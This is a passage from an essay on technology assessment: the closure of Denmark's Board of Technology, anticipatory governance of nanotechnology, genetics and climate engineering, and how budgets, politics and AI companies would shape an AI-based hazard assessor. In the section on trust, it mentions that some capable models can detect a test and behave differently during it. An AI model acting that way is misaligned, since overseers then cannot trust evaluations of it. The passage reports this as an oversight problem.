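The board had already survived a bill to abolish it. The Progress Party, which campaigned for lower taxes, introduced the bill in 1988 to save DKK 11.4 million. The debate appears in Folketinget's *Forespørgsel vedr. byernes miljø- og trafikproblemer* (1988), after an unrelated one on city traffic. Mogens Elvensø accused the board of frightening the public with misleading press releases about the electric fields around toasters and cookers. He quoted an engineering magazine that expected the board's DKK 23 million biotechnology campaign to spread more confusion.

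Marianne Jelved, a Social Liberal, replied that an editorial was not evidence. She also pointed out that one of the bill's sponsors, Behnke, was the board's chairman and had worked hard that June to get it more money. Haarder admitted he had never been an enthusiast, but the three governing parties had agreed to improve the board instead of closing it. The Conservatives wanted to wait for an evaluation already under way. Every other party that spoke opposed the bill.

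The accusation of bias therefore did the board little harm, and an agreement between political parties protected it. A much broader agreement closed the board in 2011, although nobody in government was accusing it of anything.

### The budget deal of 2011

On 15 November 2011 the three governing parties and the five opposition parties agreed to add DKK 300 million to a reserve for research, bringing it to DKK 986 million. Part of the money would come from ending the Danish Board of Technology's state grant. This saved about DKK 10 million a year (roughly €1.3 million), or about 3 per cent of the increase.

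The board's leaders appear to have had no warning. The next day, its director and two of its governors called the decision shocking in *Nedlæggelse af Teknologirådet* (Klüver, 2011). They had heard a rumour that parliament meant to keep the board and pay it for individual pieces of work. The government had set aside only enough money to wind it up.

The ministry then consulted on the closure and received 106 replies by the deadline, most of them critical (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, *Kommenteret høringsoversigt*, 2012). CO-industri, a federation of industrial unions, supported the plan because it protected money for research. The environmental group NOAH found it ironic that politicians had involved no one in the decision to close a body whose purpose was to involve citizens.

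Morten Østergaard, the research minister, did not dispute the board's expertise. He said the parties had given priority to research, and that closure would open the field to other organisations, including private ones. Many respondents wanted an international evaluation first, and the board itself had asked for one in 2010 and 2011. Østergaard refused on the correct ground that an evaluation would not produce more money for research, but it would have shown parliament what would be lost by closing the board.

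The board also argued that the saving was misleading, because it had signed European Union (EU) contracts worth DKK 13 million in 2011. The ministry answered that the EU usually expects recipients to pay part of the cost, so the board could not cover its running costs from such contracts alone. It added that other organisations could bid for the EU money instead.

The board proposed that parliament leave the 1995 law in force and look for new money in 2013, since the deal covered only the board's grant. Congress had also left OTA's law in force, though it has not yet revived OTA. The Danish parliament chose instead to repeal its law. In April 2012 its research committee praised the board's independence and impartiality in Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), but recommended abolishing the board by passing the bill without amendment.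 Haarder, by then an opposition member, was among those who signed the report.

### A private foundation

In January 2012 the board proposed turning itself into a private foundation that would earn its own income and use any surplus for the public good. The foundation opened on 20 June. In *Svar på L 79*, a written answer to parliament, the minister said he liked the idea but ruled out a fixed grant (Østergaard, 2012). Parliament could buy work from the foundation under normal public purchasing rules.

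The foundation expected a turnover of around DKK 9 million a year from local and regional authorities, government agencies, European institutions and, it hoped, charities. It planned to work more for decision-makers outside parliament, and to use its methods on problems in which technology played a smaller part. It also promised rules to keep its projects independent of their funders.

Such rules can protect a study's findings only after somebody has commissioned it. The old grant had let the governors start work without an outside client. A university or company is unlikely to pay for a public forecast that its own research is dangerous, so an AI-based assessor funded by commissions might produce honest forecasts and still miss the most important subjects.

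### Admirers without votes

The Board had distinguished foreign support, probably unusual for a public body of its size. In *Planned Closure of the Danish Board of Technology* (Burchardt 2011), Ulla Burchardt, who chaired the Bundestag's research committee, told the Danish parliament that many countries looked to Denmark for inspiration. Researchers from Taiwan, Japan, Australia and the United States also wrote in. None of these supporters could vote in a Danish election, so politicians could ignore them with only a little embarrassment.

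The praise in the consultation replies may even have made closure easier. In a later answer to parliament, the ministry's *Svar på L 79* (2012), Østergaard said the replies suggested that the foundation should have a good chance of competing for work. *Nature* had called the closure "ill-conceived", but it too advised the board to find more outside funding and to serve decision-makers beyond parliament.

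Public participation did not create a large group of defenders either. Twenty conferences of about 16 people each would have involved only some 320 panel members in a quarter of a century. The organisers chose people with no stake in the subject, which made the panels fairer but also made their members unlikely to lobby for the board after the conference. The board admitted in its reply that it needed to be more visible and to work more with the press.

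In Denmark, more than 100 staff at Roskilde University signed a protest against the closure, and environmental and adult education groups also objected. But the money was going to research, so Danish scientists as a group stood to gain from the deal, and some of the organisations that helped run the board were less committed to it. The Danish Employers' Confederation, which nominated one of the governors, seems to have declined to comment. Opponents also had no uncommitted party to turn to, because every Danish party in parliament had signed the deal.

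Having members of parliament among its governors might not have saved the Danish board. The Flemish parliament in Belgium had its own Institute for Society and Technology, with both politicians and scientists on its board, and closed it in 2012 too. Johan Evers, one of the institute's project managers, had written to the Danish ministry during the consultation on closing the Danish board.

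## Foresight inside research programmes: nanotechnology, genetics and climate engineering

OTA and the European offices studied research from the outside and reported to politicians, who decided whether to act. In the early 2000s a group of American scholars tried to build assessment into research programmes, so that scientists could use it while they were still deciding what to do. They called this anticipatory governance. Its best-known advocate is David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University.

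Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines the term as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible", a phrase that responds to the Collingridge dilemma. His *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010) divides the work into foresight, which means thinking through several plausible futures; engagement, which brings in members of the public; and integration, which puts social researchers to work alongside scientists. Guston argues that each depends on the others. For example, citizens need futures to discuss, and a social researcher in a laboratory needs to know what citizens care about. Doing all three at once takes large, multi-year grants.

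### Rehearsal instead of prediction

Guston rejects prediction. He traces "anticipation" to Latin words for taking possession of something beforehand, and connects it with "capacity". The idea is close to a rehearsal. A hospital can run a drill for a train crash without forecasting one, and the drill may reveal practical problems, such as a lift too small for two trolleys.

The Arizona researchers held one such exercise with a laboratory that was developing a tabletop device to scan blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before a patient had symptoms. A forecaster might estimate the chance that a tenth of American clinics will use the device by a certain date. Participants in a scenario workshop might instead imagine three futures: insurers demand the scan, people test themselves at home and learn of diseases that nobody can treat, or only rich hospitals own the machine. The scientists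 then consider what they would want to have built in each. According to Guston, the workshop led the scientists to change the focus of their research, but he does not say how.

Scenarios are not meant to come true, so nobody can check them once a date has passed, as they could a forecast. This makes it hard to tell a good foresight exercise from a merely enjoyable one. The Arizona researchers ran into this problem with their own scenarios. They wanted them to be plausible, found that the idea of plausibility was poorly developed, and held an international workshop on it in November 2009. One early suggestion was that plausibility might complement probability, or even replace it.

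Replacing forecasts with scenarios would not help a funder choose between two experiments that could each plausibly end in disaster, because the funder needs to know which disaster is more likely. But a forecaster can only estimate the chance of a harm that somebody has thought of, and scenarios are a good way to think of more.

### The Arizona centre

In 2003, eight years after closing OTA, Congress passed a law on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. The law called for research on nanotechnology's effects on society, for laboratory research to take account of public concerns, and for regular public input. It named consensus conferences, the method the Danish board was famous for, as one way to get that input. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, observed that experts still disagreed about how to define nanotechnology but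 agreed that it would transform work, privacy, security and health.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, first planned a single centre costing about $13 million but then split the money. Arizona State University received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010, and the University of California, Santa Barbara, received $5 million. Harvard and the University of South Carolina had smaller projects, according to *Scientists to assess societal implications of nanotechnology* (2005).

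Arizona had proposed four research themes and had to drop two. It kept privacy and security, and human enhancement, meaning the use of technology to extend people's physical or mental abilities. It dropped equity, which it later restored in another form, and environmental health and safety, the theme closest to research hazards.

NSF renewed the grant for another five years with $6.5 million, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*. This brought the centre's ten-year total to $12.7 million, about what it had originally requested. The federal nanotechnology programme was spending more than $1 billion a year, so the centre's share was roughly 0.1 per cent.

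The staff searched databases of papers and patents to see where the field was heading, and surveyed scientists and the public. They wrote short scenes set in possible futures and had scientists check them for technical mistakes. They ran a monthly discussion evening in Phoenix that drew 40 to 50 people.

Their most ambitious public event was the National Citizens' Technology Forum in spring 2008, an American version of the Danish consensus conference. Groups in six parts of the country met in person and online to discuss human enhancement. Guston thought the forum proved that ordinary people could make discerning judgments about an emerging technology, though he accepted that concerns about the online sessions and the demands on people's time were reasonable. He also asked who would ever run such a forum to influence policy directly. Nobody in government had to respond to the citizens' conclusions,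 whereas the Danish panels had at least reported to a parliament.

Evidence that the centre influenced policy is hard to find. Guston lists contacts with GAO, CRS, the Environmental Protection Agency and the White House science office, and more than 50 visitors from 15 countries, but he names no federal decision that changed as a result. The clearest practical use of the centre's work was in Phoenix, where two of its researchers worked with the city on its long-term plan, developing scenarios and consulting residents.

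By 2010 NSF already planned to end the programme that funded both centres. The Arizona centre wound down in the mid-2010s after its second grant, and Guston and others continued the work in a new school at the university. Unlike OTA and the Danish board, the centre did not lose its funding in a political fight. Its five-year grants spared it a yearly vote, much as the Bundestag office's contracts do, but nobody had promised to replace them.

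### Social researchers in the laboratory

The centre's largest test of integration was the Socio-Technical Integration Research project. It trained ten doctoral students and placed them in laboratories in North America, western Europe and East Asia, for a total of twenty studies. Each student typically spent about twelve weeks in a laboratory and met regularly with scientists to discuss decisions as they arose. The student asked what choice had come up, what the scientist was taking into account, what the alternatives were, and what might follow from each.

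The questions were meant to work without lecturing. Suppose a chemist uses a toxic solvent because the previous researcher did. If a colleague asks every week what else would dissolve the sample, the chemist may eventually try something safer.

Guston reports that scientists typically became more aware of the choices they were making, that some changed their laboratory practice, and that scientists often stayed in contact with the students afterward. He does not say how many of the twenty laboratories changed anything. The students who asked the questions also helped to judge the results, and a laboratory that agrees to host a social researcher is probably more open to change than most. The findings are still good evidence that scientists will alter some choices when a sympathetic outsider asks about them. Guston does not describe any laboratory that abandoned a line of research, and it would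 be surprising if one had, since a visiting doctoral student has no authority over the laboratory.

In a separate teaching project, a team met with a laboratory group five times over a semester to discuss ethics. The scientists mostly wanted to talk about how they treated their research animals, many of which were primates. This current practice troubled them more than what their results might lead to.

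The practice has spread, but in *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context*, Palmås, Benner and colleagues (2026) call the integration of social research into technical projects "uneven and frequently symbolic". Project leaders often bring in social researchers late, to manage the ethics of a plan the researchers had no part in making.

### The genome project's fixed share

Nanotechnology's planners had in mind an earlier programme, the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003 and aimed to read the whole sequence of human DNA. James Watson, who led the work at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had promised in 1988 that part of the budget would go to ethics. NIH and the Department of Energy initially set aside about 3 per cent for research on ethical, legal and social implications. In 1993 Congress required NIH's genome centre to spend at least 5 per cent on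 this research.

A fixed share has an advantage over the kind of grant Arizona received, because the money for ethics grows with the science and nobody has to negotiate it each year. Most of the ethics money went to university research on subjects such as genetic privacy and testing. Critics complained that this produced a large academic literature with no clear route to policy. In 1992 a House committee reached a similar conclusion and called for an independent body to advise on genetic policy.

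The criticism is fair for most of the grants, but the programme had some effect on law. In 1995 its working group helped draft recommendations against the use of genetic information by health insurers. The next year Congress barred group health plans from treating genetic information as a pre-existing condition, and in 2008 it passed a much broader law against genetic discrimination. Patient groups and many others had campaigned for these laws, so the programme deserves only part of the credit. Its success also concerned how companies would use the results of the research, and did not require geneticists to do anything differently.

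*Responsible research and innovation*, by Stilgoe and Guston, describes the nanotechnology programme as partly a reaction to this "more distanced" model. Its designers wanted social researchers to work in the laboratory instead of writing about it from elsewhere. But the genome programme has lasted longer than the Arizona centre. NIH's genome institute still funds such research, and it supported *Amplifying the call for anticipatory governance* (Nelson, Selin and colleagues, 2022), a short comment that Guston co-wrote.

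### Britain's balloon test

In Britain, a public research funder delayed an experiment it was funding as part of SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project that began in 2010. Its scientists were studying whether particles released high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the engineers also planned to fly a balloon on a one-kilometre hose above a disused airfield in Norfolk and spray a little water, to see how the hose behaved in the wind.

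The water posed almost no danger, but the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the main funder, still made the flight conditional on a staged review, in which the project had to satisfy a panel before it could continue. When the panel met in June 2011, it was satisfied that the test was safe and legal. But it asked the team to do more to explain the project's purpose clearly, think about where the research might lead, and find out what the public and other interested groups thought of it. In September, weeks before the planned flight, the council postponed it for about six months.

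Meanwhile, the ETC Group, which campaigns against climate engineering, persuaded more than 50 organisations to back a letter asking the government to cancel the test. The letter came months after the panel had met, so it cannot have caused the panel's doubts, though it must have made the council more comfortable with the delay. Opposition among the wider public was weaker. In workshops that social scientists ran for the project, nearly all the participants were willing to let the balloon fly, although very few were comfortable with putting particles into the stratosphere.

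Before the project began, one of its engineers and an outside adviser had applied for a patent on a similar way of delivering particles. Most of the team learned of this only about a year into the project. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, announced that the team had cancelled the test, citing the patent application and the lack of agreed rules for such experiments. The rest of the research continued.

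Without the review, the balloon would probably have flown in October 2011. The delay gave the team time to worry about the patent, and that concern seems to have done more than the campaigners to end the plan. The scientists cancelled the test themselves, so the council never had to decide whether to refuse permission.

Jack Stilgoe's book *Experiment Earth* draws on three years of work with the SPICE scientists. It is the closest account of the affair but not an independent one, because Stilgoe also helped the council develop its approach. The council was pleased enough with the method to adopt a version of it as general policy, under which researchers should anticipate, reflect, engage and act.

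SPICE is an awkward precedent for an AI-based assessor. A model asked how likely the balloon was to cause serious harm would have correctly given a probability close to zero. The panel's doubts were about where the research might lead and what the public thought of it, and the panel considered those questions only because somebody had put them on its list.

### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that much of the talk about distant technologies did harm. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) describes a common error in which a writer treats an improbable possibility as settled. The writer begins by saying that *if* machines could one day connect directly to human brains, they might be able to read minds, and concludes that society must urgently prepare to protect mental privacy. Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource, so attention given to mind-reading is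 taken away from real problems, such as the possible toxicity of nanoparticles.

Suppose a technology has a 5 per cent chance of working within twenty years, and a 20 per cent chance of doing serious damage if it works. The overall chance of serious damage is 1 per cent, but someone who overlooks the condition will put it at 20 per cent. A forecaster who has to state both probabilities is less likely to make this mistake than an ethicist who states neither.

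In 2007 Nordmann criticised speculation about immortality and enhanced human beings, not anticipatory governance itself. Still, his complaint fits the Arizona centre rather well, because when money was short it kept its theme on human enhancement and dropped the one on health and safety. In its defence, others were working on toxicity, and in 2008 NSF and the Environmental Protection Agency set up two separate centres on the environmental effects of nanomaterials.

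In a later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann criticises anticipatory governance directly. He argues that people can prepare without knowing the future. Firefighters train for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear power plant because aeroplanes do crash, which is knowledge about the present world. But he argues that people in a world transformed by a new technology will have different values, and that it is not our place to judge their technology for them. He also thinks that looking too far ahead makes people miss present developments. Fracking, an old idea, surprised energy experts who were watching for scientific breakthroughs.

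Guston had answered the 2007 criticism in 2013, before this later paper. He wrote that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future to concentrate on the present may help keep present injustices in place. The promoters of a technology will go on describing the future they want whether or not critics join in, so Guston would rather give other people the chance to describe theirs. He also denies trying to know the future. In the later paper, Nordmann quotes the ostrich remark and answers that people can imagine a better world without treating it as a forecast.

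Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, tries to settle the argument by separating four ways of approaching the future: predicting it, planning towards a chosen goal, exploring several possibilities, and examining who is promoting a particular vision and why. Nordmann's objections are strongest against prediction, which Guston also rejects, and Nordmann recommends examining other people's visions. That seems right, and it means Nordmann and Guston disagree less than they appear to.

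It does not help an AI-based assessor, though, since prediction would be its main job. Nordmann's distinction suggests that such forecasts would be safer for laboratory leaks, where there are past cases to learn from, than for the effects of an entirely new kind of organism, which belong partly to a world we don't know. The philosopher Seth Lazar draws a similar line in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*. He recommends staying within a "technological horizon", the range of worlds that people can reliably envision from present capabilities and institutions. This is harder with AI because the horizon moves so quickly.

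Neither Nordmann nor Guston measured whether worrying about remote harms crowds out worry about present ones. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested a version of the claim for AI in 2025, in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to human existence did not make people less concerned about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. This is fairly strong evidence about public opinion, but little evidence about budgets, where a dollar spent on one theme is unavailable for another.

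### Whether the funder's money blunts the warning

The bodies that paid for the science also funded all three programmes. NSF had its own reasons for funding the Arizona centre. Urueña cites earlier work that describes the centre's purpose as facilitating nanotechnology funding policy, and notes that officials in the United States and Europe were anxious about public acceptance after troubles with genomics. A funder with that worry wants to hear about problems but prefers those it can fix.

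In 2005 the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington opened a Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies with money from the Pew Charitable Trusts. The next year its chief scientist, Andrew Maynard, calculated that the federal government had spent about $11 million in 2005 on research highly relevant to the risks of nanotechnology. The government's own figure was $38.5 million. This was the kind of finding that embarrasses a funder, and it came from a group the government did not pay. The Arizona centre, by contrast, had by then given up its safety theme.

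One pair of cases cannot prove much, especially since the Arizona centre dropped the theme because its grant was smaller than planned, and there is no sign that NSF told it which themes to cut. The genome programme is more direct evidence of strain. Its working group depended on the genome agencies for staff and money. The group's chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996 in a dispute about its resources and independence, and a year later the group no longer existed.

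SPICE is evidence for the opposite view, because the funder set up the review and then acted on it. But the test was a small part of one project, and the council risked more from a public row than from a delay. It would find it harder to act on a review that threatened a whole field it had spent years building.

Access to laboratories can be as strong a constraint as money. Stilgoe and Guston acknowledge that anticipatory governance has often relied on scientists who volunteer to take part. A social researcher who publishes an alarming account of one laboratory may be refused entry to the next. This pressure acts early, on which subjects a programme studies and which laboratories it gets into, so it doesn't require anybody to falsify a result. Someone who read only the published reports would not see it.

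### The OECD's framework

Anticipatory governance has since moved from universities to governments and changed in the process. In *Anticipatory governance of solar geoengineering*, Gupta records two meanings of the term. The first is Guston's, a capacity spread through society. The second is much closer to ordinary government planning: a flexible way for decision-makers to use many possible futures to prepare for change.

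In April 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a framework for the anticipatory governance of emerging technologies. Its five parts cover shared values, strategic intelligence, public and stakeholder engagement, adaptable regulation and international cooperation. Strategic intelligence includes forecasting and horizon scanning as well as technology assessment. The framework therefore includes some of the prediction that Guston wanted to exclude, and putting social researchers into laboratories is no longer central to the approach.

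The OECD applied the framework's five parts to AI in a February 2025 paper. The framework is voluntary, but most of its visible use so far has been by the OECD itself and researchers. Ojanen and colleagues cite the framework to support the view that governments still use foresight piecemeal.

Their own study of European AI policy shows one reason why. In 2024 they invited 203 specialists to answer rounds of questions about which policies the European Union might adopt and how likely each was. Only 29 took part, mostly academics, policymakers and people from think tanks and campaign groups, so the results are a rough guide at best. The participants tended to think that the most desirable policies, including a larger role for citizens, were among the less likely to happen. They also agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on how well officials enforce them than on how cleverly they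 are drafted.

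## How budgets and politics would affect an AI-based assessor

OTA's critics complained that its studies were slow, and the Bundestag office has too few researchers to study most of the subjects politicians propose. AI models could read the literature on all of them in a few days. But a faster report would not make a minister want the answer, convince the minister's opponents that the question was framed fairly, or oblige anyone to act.

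### What current models can do

Some of the best evidence that AI could make this kind of analysis cheap comes from AI research itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments, using eight research tasks written for the study, such as selecting the data for training a language model. The model under test proposed each experiment, and a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result. Each attempt could use a single high-end processor for up to 40 hours. The researchers also gave 24 human experts the same coding system and limits, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

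The best model, Opus 5.5 from the AI company Anthropic, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (with a wide margin of error, from 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, was doubling only every 14.6 months.

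Another test in the same study is closer to an assessor's job. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, with the results of earlier experiments from the same run, and asked them to predict each score. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61 on the researchers' scale, while random variation would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. The models closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of it by around October 2030.

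These tasks all had a clear score, but a research funder has no comparable measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the comparison disadvantages the model because the human experts could see the rule. The models were also worse than people at telling real results from chance variation. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. An assessor with the same habit would report many chance results as hazards.

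Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks entirely, and the researchers treated the refusals as missing data. An assessor would ask about pathogens and nerve agents, where AI companies try hardest to make their models refuse, so it could easily be missing data on the most dangerous proposals.

Models seem weaker at judging which questions matter. Researchers at Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. Other researchers agreed with the test's answers about 77 per cent of the time. The best model matched them 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but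 mostly failed to pick better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature as of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but were far behind on concrete approaches. This matters for research hazards because the danger is often in the approach. It is easy to predict that biologists will keep modifying viruses to carry genes, but much harder to predict which modification somebody will try next.

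The most direct test of AI in assessment gave less impressive results. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes ten workshops in which 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and proposed remedies. Only some teams had an AI tool. For a companion chatbot, the teams with the tool listed 96 risks and the others listed 80, and outside raters found the risks from teams with the tool more plausible and more severe. For a system that helps allocate donor kidneys, the teams with the tool listed 46 risks and the others listed 42, with almost no difference in plausibility or severity. However, the teams with the tool proposed about twice as many remedies.

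Govers and colleagues also noticed that people tended to think of more systemic and longer-term risks, while the tool focused on errors the AI product itself might make. Assessment offices exist to find those longer-term risks. The tool ran on GPT-4.1 in the summer of 2025, so a current model might do better. The raters worked in law or AI engineering, and transplant surgeons might have scored the kidney risks differently. One participant said the team became less critical of the tool's suggestions when time was short, and a busy committee would be most likely to use such a tool under those conditions.

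Wider coverage also creates more work for people. Suppose a national funder receives 50,000 applications a year, and 50 of them describe research that is too dangerous to fund as written. An assessor that catches 45 of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will send the funder 1,044 warnings, of which about 4 per cent are correct. Somebody has to read all of them, and that person may stop reading carefully after a few hundred false alarms.

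### Why hazard forecasts are harder to score

Jaffe and Sherburn designed tasks whose results typically took less than ten minutes to score, so they could measure their models precisely. An assessor that forecasts the chance of a serious accident within five years usually has to wait the full five years to learn that nothing happened. By then it will have replaced its forecasting model several times, so its track record will mostly describe models it no longer uses.

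The researchers also repeated 24 experiments nine times each to measure how much the scores varied by chance, which is how they knew the smallest error a forecaster could achieve. Nobody can measure that minimum error the same way for a five-year forecast, because the same five years can't be repeated.

Rare events make the problem worse, even when there are hundreds of forecasts to check. Suppose an assessor gives each of 200 projects a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident, but the true chance is 2 per cent. The forecasts imply an average of two accidents, when the true average is four. There is still about a 24 per cent chance that two or fewer will happen, and the forecasts will then look good despite being half as high as they should have been.

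Testing models on past cases avoids waiting for outcomes. An assessor could give a model everything scientists had published by July 1974 and ask it how dangerous recombinant DNA would prove. But every current model's training data includes later accounts of that dispute, so the model might repeat the answer. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the most recent year of research. A hazard test built the same way would cover short periods with few disasters.

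Human experts face most of these difficulties too, so the difficulties are no reason to prefer a panel of professors. But because of them, a public body would have to choose its models mainly on their record with short-range forecasts. Anyone who disliked a long-range forecast could fairly object that this record doesn't show how accurate the models are over longer periods.

### Who would ask, believe and act

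OTA mostly worked on subjects that Congress had raised, and GAO still does. An AI-based assessor's budget could cover screening every application a funder received, so nobody would have to suspect a danger before the assessor checked for it.

Automatic screening would also produce forecasts that nobody had requested. OTA had many admirers in Congress, but too few members needed its work. A legislator who asks for a study has at least some interest in reading it, and perhaps in defending the office that wrote it. Nobody would have the same interest in one of 30,000 forecasts produced automatically in a year.

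Legislators would also have to trust the assessor's forecasts, which is a harder problem. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight works only if the overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee. Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI, ranging from sentencing software in American courts to AI companies' voluntary promises. The sentencing software is a fairly simple statistical model, so an expert could check it if the company disclosed how it worked. Disclosure may not be enough for the most capable models, some of which can detect a test and behave differently during it. Rost did all the ratings alone and offers the pattern only as a hypothesis, but the point applies to any legislator who receives a forecast from a system that nobody on the committee's staff can check. When the Pentagon attacked Ashton Carter's missile-defence paper,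 OTA's director could ask for a review from a Nobel laureate and a retired general, who could follow its argument.

Even a forecast that everybody believes has no effect until a funder or regulator acts on it. Speed helps, because a forecast is more useful before the grant decision than a year later. But OTA's reports had no legal force, and better models would not have changed that.

### Where politicians could take control

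The most direct way to control an assessment office is to close it. President Nixon created the Office of Net Assessment, a small think tank inside the Pentagon, in 1973 to look 20 to 30 years ahead. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, stayed until January 2015 and served presidents of both parties. In March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office abolished, and James Baker's ten years as its second director ended the same day. That October, Hegseth restored the office with a smaller budget and a lower rank.

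Marshall had run the office for four decades, which had made it look permanent. It had critics, including Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who had complained for years about its contracts. But it also had an advantage over OTA, because its main reader was a single powerful official who had a use for its work. The same arrangement let that official close it without a vote. An AI-based assessor inside a ministry would be in a similar position, and a minister could shrink it without abolishing it.

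Appointments would matter more at an AI-based assessor than they did at OTA, because the assessor would have fewer staff. Its director would choose the models, approve their instructions and decide which questions to rerun because the answers looked wrong. A new director of OTA, by contrast, would have inherited about 200 people with their own professional standards.

A government can also keep the office and change its job. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Both governments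 could make these changes without new legislation because the institutes had no founding laws.

Work on biological and chemical dangers survived both changes. In Britain it became more central, so someone concerned only with research hazards might have welcomed the new name. The work survived because ministers still wanted it, and they could have dropped it in the same announcement. If an assessor screened everything automatically, the power to request a study would matter less and the power to exempt a subject would matter more. A government could exempt military research, for example, and the assessor's totals would look as complete as before.

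Politicians could also influence an AI-based assessor through the choice of model. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to keep out, and it told agencies to make suppliers pay for removing a model that broke the terms. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December. Under the order, the executive branch decides what counts as neutral, and a company with many government customers has good reason to please it. The order would not cover an assessor that belonged to Congress, but that assessor would probably still use the same models.

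A change to a model's instructions is much harder to notice. Suppose the assessor's models have standing instructions to count deaths anywhere in the world, and a new director limits them to deaths in the country that pays for the research. For a project with a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, 900 of them abroad, the expected loss would drop from ten deaths to one, although the evidence is unchanged. At OTA, such a change would have needed the cooperation of analysts who could object, resign or call a journalist.

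Whoever controls the release of the assessor's forecasts can withhold an embarrassing one by arguing that it would help attackers. That will often be true of forecasts about research hazards, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether one was withheld for security or to avoid embarrassment.

### Dependence on AI companies

A company can also capture an assessor by controlling the evidence it sees, the findings it may publish or the models it runs on. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, had unusually good access to a leading company, Anthropic, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal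 data on models, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate was uncertain: it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

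According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to take out confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is believable, but it covers almost everything worth knowing about how a leading company does research. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was honest, but readers still could not check most of the reasons for METR's conclusion and had to take it largely on trust.

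The access was still worth having. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of slightly less than a doubling but described more than a doubling as plausible. METR, which had read both versions, suggested that describing the speed-up as roughly twofold would have been more informative. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody outside the company could have made that correction from the public report alone. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that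 it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it cited expectations for future models, not observations of current ones.

METR does not seem to have softened its views to keep its access. In May, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic still gave METR access three months later. But the company could refuse next time without breaking any publicly known agreement. In 1984, the CIA similarly stopped supplying secret publications for OTA's missile-defence study, and OTA could do little about it.

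The cryptography dispute of December 2026 was a more serious test, because it concerned a real research hazard and Anthropic and OpenAI found it first. Their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The weaknesses did not affect the newer federal standards for quantum-resistant encryption, and both companies planned to move their own systems to it in the first half of 2027.

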